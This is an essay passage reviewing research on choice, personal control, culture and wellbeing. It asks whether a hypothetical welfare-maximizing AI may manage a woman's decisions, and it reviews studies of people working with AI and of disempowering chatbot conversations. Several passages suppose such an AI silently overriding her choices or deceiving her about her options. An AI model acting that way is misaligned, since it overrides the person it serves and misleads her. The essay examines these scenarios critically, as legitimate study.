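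Having too little choice was also more strongly linked to dissatisfaction than having too much. This is notable partly because Iyengar and Schwartz had done a lot to popularize the idea of choice overload. But the survey doesn't show that more options would make people happier. Someone who dislikes her apartment may say she had too few to choose from when her real problem was the rent. People may also fail to notice overload. The shoppers who left the larger jam display without buying anything might have said they were glad to see so many jams.

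### Decisions nobody wants to make

A person can suffer from making a decision even when there are only two options. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied the decision to end a baby's life support. They analyzed interviews with American parents, who had made the decision themselves, and French parents, whose doctors had made it for them. They also ran three laboratory studies in which people imagined being in this situation.

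According to Medical Xpress (2009), people who made the choice themselves were more confident that it was the best one than those whose doctors chose for them, but they also had more negative feelings. People disliked both having to decide and having doctors decide for them.

The interviews alone can't show that deciding caused the parents' distress, because French and American hospitals differ in many other ways, including how doctors talk to families. The laboratory studies largely avoid this problem, since they compared cases where the participant made the decision with cases where a doctor made the same one. But the participants had not lost a child, and people may be poor at imagining how they would feel months after such a loss.

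Botti and colleagues attribute the negative feelings to people's sense that they personally caused the outcome. In the last study, a doctor described ending life support as "the only thing to do", and people who made the choice after hearing this felt better. The doctor's words probably made them feel less responsible for the decision, even though it was still theirs to make.

Silent override could cause the same guilt without giving people the decision. If Ruth told the system to take her dying son off life support, she could feel as guilty as if the decision had been hers, even if the system would have done it whatever she said. If the system cared only about her feelings, it might do better to make the decision itself openly, or to tell her falsely that there was no alternative.

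But parents whose doctors decided also resented it, so openly taking the decision has a drawback too. Revocable delegation might suit Ruth better: she could ask the doctors to decide and keep the right to stop them. That might spare her some guilt, or she might feel guilty anyway because she could have said no. We can't tell from Botti and colleagues' results which is more likely, and it may depend on whether she has to confirm the decision at the end.

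Even in this extreme case, people who disliked deciding were not happy to lose their say. Ruth might want a firm recommendation from the doctors, or a list of six funds instead of six hundred, and still want to be able to refuse. Shortening the list leaves her with real control as long as the remaining funds differ in ways that matter to her and she can ask to see the others. If the system chose six funds that would all give her the same result, picking one would give her no control over that result.

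## How the value of choice varies between cultures

Most of the choice experiments described so far took place in the United States or Western Europe, where many people see deciding for oneself as part of being an adult. If people elsewhere care less about making their own decisions, a welfare-maximizing AI might have good reason to leave decisions to Ruth in Chicago but not to a woman like her in Kyoto. In 1999, Iyengar and Lepper, who later published the jam experiment, reported two experiments that compared American children from different cultural backgrounds.

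### Puzzles chosen by mothers and strangers

The first experiment took place in San Francisco's Japantown. Half the children were Anglo American, and the other half were children of Japanese or Chinese immigrants and spoke their parents' language at home. *Indecision making* describes how "Ms. Smith" showed each child six piles of word puzzles, on subjects such as animals and food, and six marking pens. Some children chose for themselves, Ms. Smith chose for others, and the rest heard that their mothers had chosen.

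Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, and less motivated when anyone else chose for them, including their mothers. Asian American children were most motivated when they thought their mothers had chosen, but the experimenter's choice did not have this effect.

In the second experiment, fifth-graders played a computer math game. Some made trivial choices, such as which icon to use as a game piece. Others got the same icons but were told that their classmates, or students at another school, had picked them. *What Drives Whom?* (Hernandez and Iyengar, 2001) reports that the European American children benefited more from making these choices, which led them to want harder problems, get more involved in the game and like math more. Asian American children were most motivated when their classmates had chosen.

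Everyone had the same icons, so better icons can't explain these results. But these experiments, like the ones with rewards, measured interest in a task rather than wellbeing. They also don't show that Asian American children are happy to let just anyone decide for them. How the woman in Kyoto responds to an AI system choosing for her may depend on whether she sees it as more like her mother or more like Ms. Smith.

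Iyengar and Lepper explained their results with a theory by Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama. In this theory, Westerners mostly see themselves as separate individuals with their own qualities to express, while East Asians see themselves mainly through their relationships and try to fit in with the people close to them. A girl who thinks of herself first as a daughter may feel that following her mother's choice is part of who she is.

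Other experiments fit the theory. In one, Steven Heine and Darrin Lehman had people choose between two CDs they found equally attractive. Afterwards, North Americans liked the chosen CD more and the other one less, but Japanese participants showed no comparable change. If Ruth is like the North Americans, choosing a fund could make her like it a little more. Silent override would give her the same benefit, because she would think she had the fund she chose.

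In a 1999 study of only 56 people, Heejung Kim and Markus found that 74 percent of Americans chose a pen in an uncommon color, compared with 24 percent of Asians. *Selecting the special or choosing the common?* repeated the study with 729 people, and 62.5 percent of the Americans chose the uncommon color, significantly more than among the Chinese participants. The difference seems to be real, though probably smaller than it first looked. But we can't infer from a preference for uncommon colors how much people would mind if somebody else chose the pen for them.

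### Choosing for oneself and acting willingly

Cultural psychologists conclude from such findings that personal choice is partly an ideal of particular cultures. In *Let your preference be your guide*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) compared middle-class Indians with North Americans in six studies, and questioned whether people everywhere base their choices on their preferences and are always motivated to express them. Chen, Vansteenkiste and Beyeres (2013) describe a stronger view, that autonomy benefits only people in Western societies because elsewhere it conflicts with the value people place on depending on each other.

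Self-determination theorists reply that Iyengar and Lepper tested choice rather than autonomy, which self-determination theory defines as acting willingly. In 2000, Deci and Ryan argued that people can adopt the wishes of those close to them as their own. An Asian American child who trusted her mother's choice of puzzle could therefore have worked on it as willingly as if she had picked it herself.

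Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, tested this reply in Hong Kong. In their first study, 56 children rated their motivation for an after-school course and answered questions about how their mothers treated them. Motivation averaged 5.09 out of 6 among the 33 children who had picked their own course and 4.51 among the 23 whose mothers had picked it. But choosing made a clear difference only for children who did not feel close to their mothers.

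Perhaps mothers who are close to their children just know what the children like. To rule this out, Bao and Lam let one class of 27 children choose between word puzzles about people, animals and places. They gave the same puzzles to another class of 31 but told these children that their mothers had chosen the puzzles. Again, choice mattered less to children who felt close to their mothers. As in the Arden House study, though, the researchers assigned whole groups rather than individuals, so other differences between the two classes may have affected the result.

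The mothers in this experiment had not really chosen the puzzles, but the children believed they had and responded to that belief. A system that optimized only for Ruth's motivation could deceive her in the same way by telling her that her son had recommended a fund.

All of these children were Chinese, so the experiment does not replicate Iyengar and Lepper's comparison between cultures. Closeness alone is unlikely to explain the cultural difference they found, because many of the Anglo American children were presumably close to their mothers too, and they still lost interest when their mothers chose.

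Among the 99 children in Bao and Lam's last study, those who felt more autonomous were more motivated, regardless of how close they were to their teacher. This supports the theorists' claim that willingness matters even where choice doesn't. But willingness and motivation are hard to tell apart. In the first study, one of the three motivation questions asked how willing the children were to attend the course.

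The results of Tripathi (2018) are harder for the theory to explain. In an online experiment, instructions designed to support autonomy made American professionals more motivated but Indian professionals less motivated. The difference was so large that the two groups' results hardly overlapped. When judging messages meant to motivate workers, Indians were also much more likely than Americans to prefer one about obligations over one about personal choice.

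Self-determination theorists could answer that the instructions appealed to personal choice, and that many Indians willingly do what they feel obliged to do. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how willing they felt after reading the instructions. If the Indian participants felt more willing but worked less, that would count against the theory. Effects this large are also rare in psychology, so a replication would help.

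The theory has more support from evidence about wellbeing than from evidence about motivation. Pan, Gauvain and Schwartz (2013) cite research that linked autonomy to psychological wellbeing among Canadians, Chinese Canadians and Singaporeans. *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* (2025) combined 238 studies with 126,423 participants. Children whose parents supported their autonomy tended to have higher wellbeing (r = 0.30). The correlation was still 0.26 after adjustment for psychological control, meaning pressure such as making a child feel guilty. Children whose parents used more psychological control tended to score higher on measures such as distress (r = 0.26).

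These links held across world regions and in both more and less individualistic countries, which is good evidence against the claim that autonomy helps only Westerners. But the studies are correlational, and parents can support a child's autonomy without letting the child decide, for example by explaining a rule or listening to objections.

These findings fit together if people everywhere do better when they act willingly but differ in whose decisions they can willingly accept. An AI couldn't infer from Ruth's nationality whose decisions she would willingly accept, since this varied even among children in one Hong Kong study, depending on how they got on with their mothers. It would have to ask her which decisions she wants to make herself and whom she trusts to make the rest.

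### Freedom and happiness across countries

Experiments with puzzles and pens are too short to show whether living in a freer society makes people happier. Fischer and Boer (2011), in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*, compared 63 societies to find out whether a country's wealth or its individualism better predicts its people's wellbeing. Individualism here means how far a society lets people run their own lives instead of expecting them to put the group first. The data came from questionnaires about anxiety, burnout or general psychological health, filled in by 420,599 people.

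People in more individualistic societies had fewer symptoms, and individualism was consistently a better predictor than wealth. Where wealth by itself predicted wellbeing, the link disappeared once the analysis included individualism, according to HealthDay's *Freedom More Important to Happiness Than Wealth, Study Finds*. Fischer and Boer suggest that wealth may help only because it makes societies more individualistic.

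Medical Xpress' *Money can't buy happiness* (2011) also reports signs that the benefits of independence have a limit. In some of the most individualistic societies, such as the United States, greater independence from family seemed to go with more stress.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether wealth explains the link between individualism and wellbeing. In 1995 Ed Diener and colleagues found that individualism predicted wellbeing across 55 countries even after they adjusted for income. Three years later, Peggy Schyns found that income did explain the link. When she looked at rich and poor countries separately, individualism predicted happiness only in the rich ones. Perhaps the freedom to choose how to live does little for the happiness of people who can't afford the alternatives.

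Ronald Inglehart and colleagues (2008) found that happiness rose over time in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, alongside economic growth, more democracy and greater tolerance. But these changes often happen together, so it is hard to tell which of them made people happier.

National comparisons have other weaknesses:

- Fischer and Boer had data on more than 400,000 people but only 63 societies. For a question about societies, the smaller number limits what we can learn, much as the number of floors did at Arden House.
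- A pattern between countries may not hold for the people in them. Freer countries could be happier because they have honest courts and good hospitals, which help people who make few decisions as well as those who make many.
- People count choices differently. When Iyengar asked students in Kyoto to write down every choice they made in a day, the Americans included brushing their teeth and hitting the snooze button, but the Japanese did not. A survey that asked both groups how much choice they had could find a difference even if they lived in the same way.

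Individualism also differs from real control. A society can encourage people to follow their own path even if their success depends on luck or money. People in less free countries often have self-serving governments as well, so we can't use these data to predict how Ruth would do under open management.

### Changing the world or adjusting to it

Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982) argued in *Changing the World and Changing the Self* that a person who accepts someone else's decision may be seeking control in another way. They distinguished primary control, which means bringing the world into line with one's wishes, from secondary control, which means bringing oneself into line with the world. They thought researchers on learned helplessness had been too quick to conclude that passive people no longer wanted control.

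Suppose Ruth's choir moves its rehearsals from the afternoon to the evening, when she is tired. She could ask the director to move them back, which would be an attempt at primary control. Or she could accept the new time. Rothbaum and colleagues described four forms of secondary control, which might look like this in her case:

| Form | What Ruth does |
|---|---|
| Predictive | She tells herself she could never persuade anyone, so she won't be disappointed |
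| Illusory | She thinks of herself as a lucky person and waits for the schedule to change |
| Vicarious | She identifies with the director and takes pride in his decisions |
| Interpretive | She decides the new time is worth it because people with jobs can now join |

None of these gives Ruth any real control over when the choir meets. An afternoon nap wouldn't either, but it might give her real control over how tired she is.

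Whether she should adjust depends partly on how likely she is to get the schedule changed. Suppose she would rate her enjoyment of an afternoon rehearsal at 8 out of 10, and an evening one at 4, or 6 if she adjusts to it. The rehearsals will stay in the evening unless she asks, and asking has no downside for her. If there is a 30 percent chance that the director will agree, she can expect 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2 from asking without adjusting.

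| Chance that he agrees | Only ask | Only adjust | Ask, then adjust if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

Ruth does best if she asks first and adjusts if she has to. This fits Rothbaum and colleagues' view that people cope best when they combine the two kinds of control. They also thought people usually turn to secondary control after trying and failing to change things, though they admitted that the evidence was far from clear and that people often go back and forth between the two.

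In 1984 Weisz, Rothbaum and Thomas Blackburn argued that Americans put more emphasis on primary control and the Japanese on secondary control, which involves adjusting oneself to circumstances. This adjustment can take a lot of effort. Hernandez and Iyengar describe an experiment by Heine and colleagues in which Canadians and Japanese took a fake creativity test and then had the chance to work on a similar task alone. Canadians worked longer if they thought they had done well, but the Japanese worked longer if they thought they had failed. The Japanese participants' persistence after failure is the opposite of helplessness, and may reflect a wish to correct their weaknesses.

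Researchers later used the term "secondary control" in such different ways that it became hard to draw conclusions about it. Morling and Evered (2006), in *Secondary Control Reviewed and Defined*, proposed defining it as accepting one's circumstances and adjusting oneself to fit them. By this definition, Ruth's nap and her change of mind about the new time would count, but waiting for her luck to turn would not. Adjustment would count even if the person didn't feel in control of anything.

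Under open management, Ruth might adjust to the AI system in the same way as to the choir director. She could come to identify with it and take pride in how well it invests her money. She might then be quite content without real control over her savings, and no one would have deceived her.

### Contentment without power

Suppose the system has managed Ruth's life for ten years, and she no longer wants to decide anything herself. We could interpret this in two very different ways.

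One view is that Ruth's acceptance is good for her. She is content, and it would be odd to tell her she ought to be frustrated. Some limits are permanent, like the death of her husband, and people who keep fighting them only wear themselves out. Rothbaum and colleagues expected secondary control to feel safer than primary control, with less extreme highs and lows. Cultural psychologists might add that someone who thinks Ruth must be missing something is judging her by an American ideal.

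The other possibility is that Ruth has adapted to deprivation. Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" when people form it because better options are out of reach. Jon Elster's best-known example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want very little, so their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. If that happened to Ruth, the system got her to want less instead of giving her what she wanted.

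Acceptance can also outlast the situation that made it sensible. Rothbaum and colleagues point out that passive behavior often continues long after it has stopped being useful, as with the dogs that experimenters had to drag to the safe side of the box. Ruth may have stopped asking for things when she had no chance of getting them, and never noticed that the chance had risen to 90 percent.

Hedonists would mostly side with the first view, since they think a contented life is good however the contentment came about. But even they should worry if Ruth could have been happier. In the choir example, she gets 6 out of 10 by adjusting without asking, and might never find out that she could have had nearly 8.

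It seems reasonable to judge a person's acceptance of a limit partly by whether anyone could remove it. Nobody can bring back Ruth's husband, so she gives up nothing she could otherwise have had by making peace with his death. But the system is what keeps her from managing her money, and it could stop at any time, so it should not treat her resignation as proof that she is better off without those decisions. Her contentment would be better evidence if she had delegated the decisions and could take them back, provided she remembered this and still felt able to make them.

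## What people give up to keep a decision in their own hands

A person who has got used to open management may not know whether she would like her decisions back. Economists look for an answer in people's behavior rather than their contentment. They let people choose between deciding for themselves and earning more by letting someone else decide. The earnings people give up to keep the decision are called the control premium.

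### Separating the decision from its result

Suppose Ruth turns down a fund manager who would probably earn her $500 more a year. She may like making her own investment decisions, which would give control intrinsic value for her. She may also think she is the better investor, or want to take fewer risks than the manager would. Control would then have instrumental value, because she keeps it for the results. In *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) argue that surveys and everyday behavior can hardly ever separate the two.

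Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to do it in the laboratory. They paired participants as a "principal" and an "agent". The principal started with the right to choose a project that would earn points for both of them. Whoever held this right also decided how much effort to put in, and paid for it. An effort of 60 meant a 60 percent chance of success. The experiment then went as follows:

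1. The principal said which project and how much effort she would choose if she kept the right.
2. She also stated the least effort she would accept from the agent. If the agent offered at least that much, the agent got the right. Otherwise she kept it. At this minimum, keeping the decision and giving it away should be equally attractive to her.
3. Later, the researchers turned the two situations into plain lotteries with the same chances and payoffs, but with nothing to decide. For each lottery, she stated the sure payment she would consider equally good.

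If she cares only about results, the two sure payments should be the same. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | She keeps the decision | The agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (chance of success) | 60% | 75% |
| Her points if the project succeeds | 184 | 180 |
| Her points if it fails | 64 | 100 |
| Her average points | 136 | 160 |
| Sure payment she considers equally good | 130 | 150 |

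She gave up the decision only for a lottery worth 20 points more to her than the 130 she would have had by keeping it. The decision was therefore worth 20 points to her, or about 15 percent of the 130. If she had cared only about her average points, she would have let the agent decide at an effort of 45, because her average would then have been 0.45 × 180 + 0.55 × 100 = 136.

Most principals placed a positive value on the decision right, and the average value was about 17 percent. But Freundt, Herz and Kopp acknowledge that the earlier experiment, which Herz also worked on, did not isolate a preference for autonomy. The principal's decision also affected the agent's earnings, so some principals may have valued power over another person.

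### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) removed this power over others. Their 108 participants, mostly University of Delaware students, took a quiz. In the main version, participants previewed questions from their own quiz and from a partner's, and estimated the chance that each question would be answered correctly. They then made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if their partner answered a different one correctly.

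Suppose Ruth gives herself a 50 percent chance and her partner a 60 percent chance. If she bets on herself anyway, she gives up an average of $2 (0.10 × $20) by her own estimate.

Participants bet on themselves in 59.9 percent of their choices. They would have done so 50 percent of the time if they had held accurate beliefs and had no interest in control, and 56.3 percent of the time if they had simply followed their own estimates. Overconfidence therefore explains about two thirds of the excess, and the control premium about one third. The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19, or 8 to 15 percent of what participants could expect to earn from the bet, depending on how one treats people whose choices fit either a small premium or none. On the stricter method, 45 of the 69 people with consistent choices had no premium, 18 would pay for control (about $3 on average), and 6 would pay to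 avoid it.

In the version published in 2014, Owens and colleagues report a wider gap. People bet on themselves 64.9 percent of the time, when their beliefs justified doing so only 56.4 percent of the time. In the 2012 version, 64.9 percent is the figure for a separate group of 22 people who saw the quiz questions while choosing and never estimated probabilities. If the published figure comes from the same group, overconfidence may explain some of the gap, since people looking at a question might feel surer of the answer than the others did when they made their estimates.

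Researchers may also underestimate the premium. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* points out that researchers often measure people's confidence by offering them bets on their own performance. Someone who simply likes betting on herself will then look overconfident. Owens and colleagues used a method of this kind and accept that it may have raised people's stated confidence and so hidden part of the premium.

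### Keeping a choice that makes no difference

In the quiz, people who bet on themselves had real control over their pay, because they could try harder. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, used a task that gave participants no such control. Participants were asked to pick the better of two colored shapes repeatedly, and to look for any rules that made some shapes better. There were no rules, and every pick had a 50 percent chance of being right. A correct pick won £10 in some rounds and avoided a £10 loss in others.

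Participants could also hand each choice to a computer advisor after seeing its success rate and fee. Delegating would have paid off in half the rounds, but the 50 people in the analysis delegated in only about 29 percent. They kept the choice almost half the time when they should have delegated, but delegated only about 5 percent of the time when they should have kept it.

In rounds played for gains, people could expect £5 from choosing themselves, but they became as likely to delegate as not only when the advisor was worth £8.15. That is like refusing a free advisor until it is right about 82 percent of the time. The premium they put on choosing for themselves was therefore £3.15 for gains, and £4.18 for losses. Participants thought they were right 57 percent of the time, and allowing for this overconfidence lowers the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53.

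People actually lost much less than these amounts, about 70 pence a round, because most of their decisions weren't close and they usually accepted very good advisors. The final payment was based on the average of ten rounds rather than their total, so keeping control cost a typical participant less than a pound.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were giving something up to keep control, because participants' estimates of how well they had chosen when to delegate were right on average. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Someone can know that she got about a quarter of these decisions wrong without knowing that nearly all her mistakes came from keeping the choice. She may also have had a hunch about a particular pair of shapes, which a single question about her overall accuracy would not pick up.

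Picking a shape had no effect on participants' chances of winning, while hiring a good advisor would have improved them. Participants gave up a real way to influence the outcome in order to keep a choice that made no difference, which complicates the view that people give something up for real control. But they did not know that their picks made no difference, so the result doesn't show that they wanted a choice without influence. A welfare-maximizing AI therefore couldn't infer from it that silently overriding Ruth's choices would still give her what she is willing to give something up for.

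### A larger experiment

Freundt and colleagues tested 1,422 people online with a simpler method. They first had each person choose repeatedly between two lotteries, adjusting one until the person liked both equally. The person would then receive one of the two, and could either choose it herself or let a stranger choose. The stranger earned a fixed fee either way. Since she liked both lotteries equally, neither overconfidence nor distrust of the stranger's judgment gave her a reason to pay to make the choice herself.

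On average, people would still pay 67 points to choose, about 5 percent of the lottery's average payout. The result was similar among the participants whose earlier choices had been most consistent, and in a laboratory replication with Swiss students. The median was only 12 points, less than 1 percent, so a minority who valued choosing highly account for much of the average. Participants earned a bonus of only about £2, so 67 points came to a few pence, and the result doesn't show whether Ruth would give up 5 percent of her savings.

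In another version, a coin toss replaced the stranger, and the average premium fell by half. So people may be paying partly to keep others out of their affairs. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* proposes a different motive, the wish to be the author of one's own outcomes. That could explain why people still paid when the alternative was a coin toss and no one else could interfere. A wish for authorship would also give Ruth a reason to object to silent override, since the outcomes would no longer be her work even if she thought they were.

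### Choice as a reward

People may give something up to keep a choice because they enjoy having it. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) showed people symbols that signaled whether they would soon get to choose or would have to accept what they were given. People liked the symbols that signaled a choice more. Brain scans also showed more activity in corticostriatal regions, which are involved in processing rewards, when people expected to choose.

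This is closer to evidence about wellbeing than a price is, because the researchers asked people what they liked. But it concerns a brief feeling of anticipation and doesn't show whether people were happier after choosing.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that choice may feel rewarding because people usually get better results when they choose for themselves. If so, the feeling reflects a rule of thumb that worked well when nobody else knew what a person needed. An AI that knew people's needs better than they did would make the rule outdated, but they might still enjoy choosing just as much. That enjoyment would be a reason to leave them some decisions even if they made them badly, though not necessarily the ones with the most at stake.

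### Paying to avoid decisions

Some people would rather not choose. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, 54 percent of people would pay to make the choice, 19 percent were indifferent, and 27 percent would pay to avoid it. Freundt and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, in which 29 percent of people were willing to pay for a coin to choose between two lotteries.

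Sunstein (2014) points out in *Choosing Not to Choose* that many people would like an institution they trust to pick their health or retirement plan. They may lack the time, or know that they understand too little about the plans. Sunstein also worked on the experiment with the shapes, and the two findings are compatible, because people can enjoy picking shapes and still dread reading about pensions.

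Some people delegate to escape blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) let one player split money equally among four people, keep most of it for himself and a second player, or leave the decision to the second player. When the two who lost out could punish the others, they mostly punished whoever had made the unfair choice, so a first player who delegated it largely escaped punishment. People may delegate in this way because they expect the other person to do what they want, so it isn't evidence that they dislike control.

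People might delegate a decision to an AI system so that they can blame it for the result. If Ruth wanted to cut her son out of her will, she might ask the system to "decide", knowing what it would recommend. The system could infer little from this about whether she wants to delegate her investment decisions.

### Self-employment and voting

Procedural utility is the wellbeing people get from how a decision is made, apart from what it leads to. Matthias Benz and Bruno Frey looked for it among the self-employed. In *The Value of Doing What You Like* (2008), they found that self-employed people in 23 countries were substantially more satisfied with their work than employees were, mainly because their work was more interesting and gave them more autonomy. In *Being Independent Is a Great Thing* (2008), they found that neither income nor working hours explained the difference.

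Nobody assigns people to self-employment at random, so selection could produce much of this result. People who value independence are more likely to start a business, and unhappy owners are more likely to close theirs, which leaves the contented ones in the survey. Researchers can control for stable personality differences by following the same people as they change jobs. But people often leave a job because they hate it, and almost any new job would then make them more satisfied. Even if self-employment makes people happier with their work, part of the reason may be the work itself rather than the freedom to decide how to do it.

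Many self-employed people also seem to earn less than they could as employees, which looks like a control premium paid over a whole career. Freundt and colleagues warn against interpreting such gaps this way, because errors in measuring income and skill could also produce them. Some self-employed people may also have expected to earn more than they did.

Switzerland offers a comparison closer to a yoked design, because foreigners live under the same policies as citizens but can't vote on them. Some cantons let citizens vote directly on many more issues than others do. In *Beyond Outcomes* (2005), Frey and Alois Stutzer reported that people in these cantons were more satisfied with their lives, but that foreigners benefited less. The extra benefit for citizens might come from having a say, or foreigners might gain less from the policies citizens vote for. However, in 2008 David Dorn and colleagues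 found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction in Switzerland after accounting for cultural differences such as language.

### Wanting control and benefiting from it

The experiments on the control premium showed that people wanted to choose and would pay a little to do so, but none tested whether people who kept a decision were better off for it. Owens and colleagues point out that someone who loses money because she overrates herself is probably worse off, but if she gives up the same money because she values control, it isn't clear that she has lost anything overall.

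People often want things that don't benefit them. A gambler may pay to keep playing and regret it by morning. The people Botti and colleagues studied disliked having doctors make a painful decision for them, but felt worse when they made it themselves. Freundt and colleagues found that willingness to pay for a choice was unrelated to scores on standard questionnaires about autonomy and locus of control. Much of the evidence linking control with wellbeing comes from those questionnaires, so we should not assume that the people who pay most for control also benefit most from it.

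How much the premium matters depends partly on what wellbeing is. On a desire theory, Ruth is better off if she gets what she wants, so her willingness to pay counts directly, at least if she understands what she is paying for. Secretly overriding her decisions would then harm her even if she never found out, provided she wants them to take effect and not just to feel that they do. A hedonist would care only about whether deciding makes Ruth feel better.

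Even if the premium did measure a benefit, it would be a limited one. Suppose the system could earn Ruth $2,000 a year on her savings, and a premium of 5 percent applies to her. She should keep the decisions if she would earn $1,950 herself, but not if she would earn $1,200. Unlike Ruth, the participants couldn't take a decision back once they had delegated it, so nobody knows how much of the premium would remain if they could. People might pay very little to avoid handing over a decision that they could reclaim the next day.

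## What happens to control when people use AI systems

Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft an email can take the task back at any moment by editing the draft, or by throwing it away and writing the email herself. Several experiments have tested how people feel when they share work with AI in this way, and one also looked at what happens when they go back to working alone.

### Writing with AI, then without it

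Suqing Wu and colleagues ran four experiments in which more than 3,500 people did tasks such as writing emails, Facebook posts and performance reviews. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both without it (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

According to the researchers' summary, reprinted in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, AI improved the work, making performance reviews longer and more analytical and emails warmer. But people felt less in control while they worked with the AI, even though ChatGPT users can normally reject whatever it writes. When they moved on to the solo task, their sense of control recovered, but their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 percent on average and their boredom rose by 20 percent. People who never used AI stayed about the same.

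Motivation fell as the sense of control came back, so a weaker sense of control probably didn't cause the drop. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most interesting. The drop might also be a contrast effect, since writing a whole email may feel tedious right after ChatGPT has written one in seconds. The researchers warn that heavy AI use could lead to burnout, but experiments that give people one task right after another can't show whether the boredom fades within hours or builds up over months.

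By contrast, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students were more motivated with AI-assisted teaching than with conventional teaching. The results may differ because a student who gets feedback from an AI tutor still has to solve the problem herself, whereas a manager has little left to do when AI writes the performance review.

### Who has the ideas

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, varied how much real control people had. They asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another story with ChatGPT on a second day. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

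| Name | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI | AI |
| Human Creativity | Student | AI |
| Copilot | Student and AI together | Student and AI together |

In the Human Confirmation group, students could approve or reject what the AI wrote but couldn't contribute their own ideas. On a seven-point scale, they rated the flexibility of the process at 4.31, compared with 5.10 when they had written alone. The other groups showed no comparable fall. Students in the Human Confirmation group were also less satisfied with the AI's help and less proud of their stories, and one felt "super removed from the content of the story". All three ways of working took about the same amount of time.

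Students who can reject a draft have some real control over the story they hand in, so the result suggests that a veto may not satisfy people if they can't contribute anything of their own. But readers also rated these stories as less interesting and less coherent, so the students may have disliked the stories rather than their own small part in them. Hosanagar and Ahn also found that the differences between groups in how flexibility changed could have been due to chance.

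The students used ChatGPT 3.5, the leading model at the time, but far more capable systems were available by the time the paper appeared. Hosanagar and Ahn expect better models to change the quality of the stories more than people's wish to shape them. This experiment can't show whether they are right. A student who sees that the AI's ideas are much better than hers might mind either more or less about leaving the story to it.

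Workers who let AI do everything may have similar complaints. Penn State describes a study of about 270 professionals that found copying and pasting AI answers can make people doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. This fits self-determination theory's claim that people need to feel competent as well as willing.

### Conversations that could disempower people

People also ask AI systems what to do about their marriages and their health, and whether they are good people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from about a week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

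They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions, including those others take on her behalf, don't match those values. This differs from real control. In their example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. Ruth would not count as disempowered if she knowingly handed her savings to a system that invested them as she would want. Under silent override she would count as disempowered, however contented she was, because she would falsely believe that she had sold her shares.

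A conversation rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment, such as those where Claude confirms a delusion, passes moral judgment on a user's partner, or writes every message the user sends on a dating app. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

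Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret taking Claude's advice won't return to the conversation to say so.

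In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. So did conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false. People may therefore be happy with a false belief as long as they don't realize it is false. Users gave much lower ratings when they had acted against their own values. These ratings are less informative, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to rate it highly.

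A rating also captures only how someone felt at the time. Training an AI on such ratings may teach it to take over more of people's decisions than is good for them. Sharma and colleagues designed conversations to invite disempowering answers and used them to test a program that scores possible replies during training. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering.

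Anthropic benefits if these problems look rare, and its own models rated the conversations. In a check, more than 95 percent of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a loose test when there are only four levels. But some results are unflattering to Anthropic. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Claude may have changed, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers published their instructions for classifying conversations, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own products.

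### Management by algorithm

Claude's users choose to ask it for advice, but a courier can't choose whether his employer uses software to assign his deliveries, plan his route and score his speed. In terms of Karasek's demand-control model, that software could both lower his control and raise the demands on him.

*Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, describes how AI can improve or worsen working conditions. It can spare people routine searching and formatting, but it can also increase monitoring and raise expectations of how much they produce. Workers who can decide how to use AI may reorganize their jobs around more interesting tasks. Those who have rigid workflows or are evaluated by an algorithm may just do what the system prescribes.

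These possibilities don't show how much say workers have lost. To measure that, researchers could compare the same jobs before and after the software arrives. They would also have to check whether anything changes when workers object.

### Letting people adjust the answer

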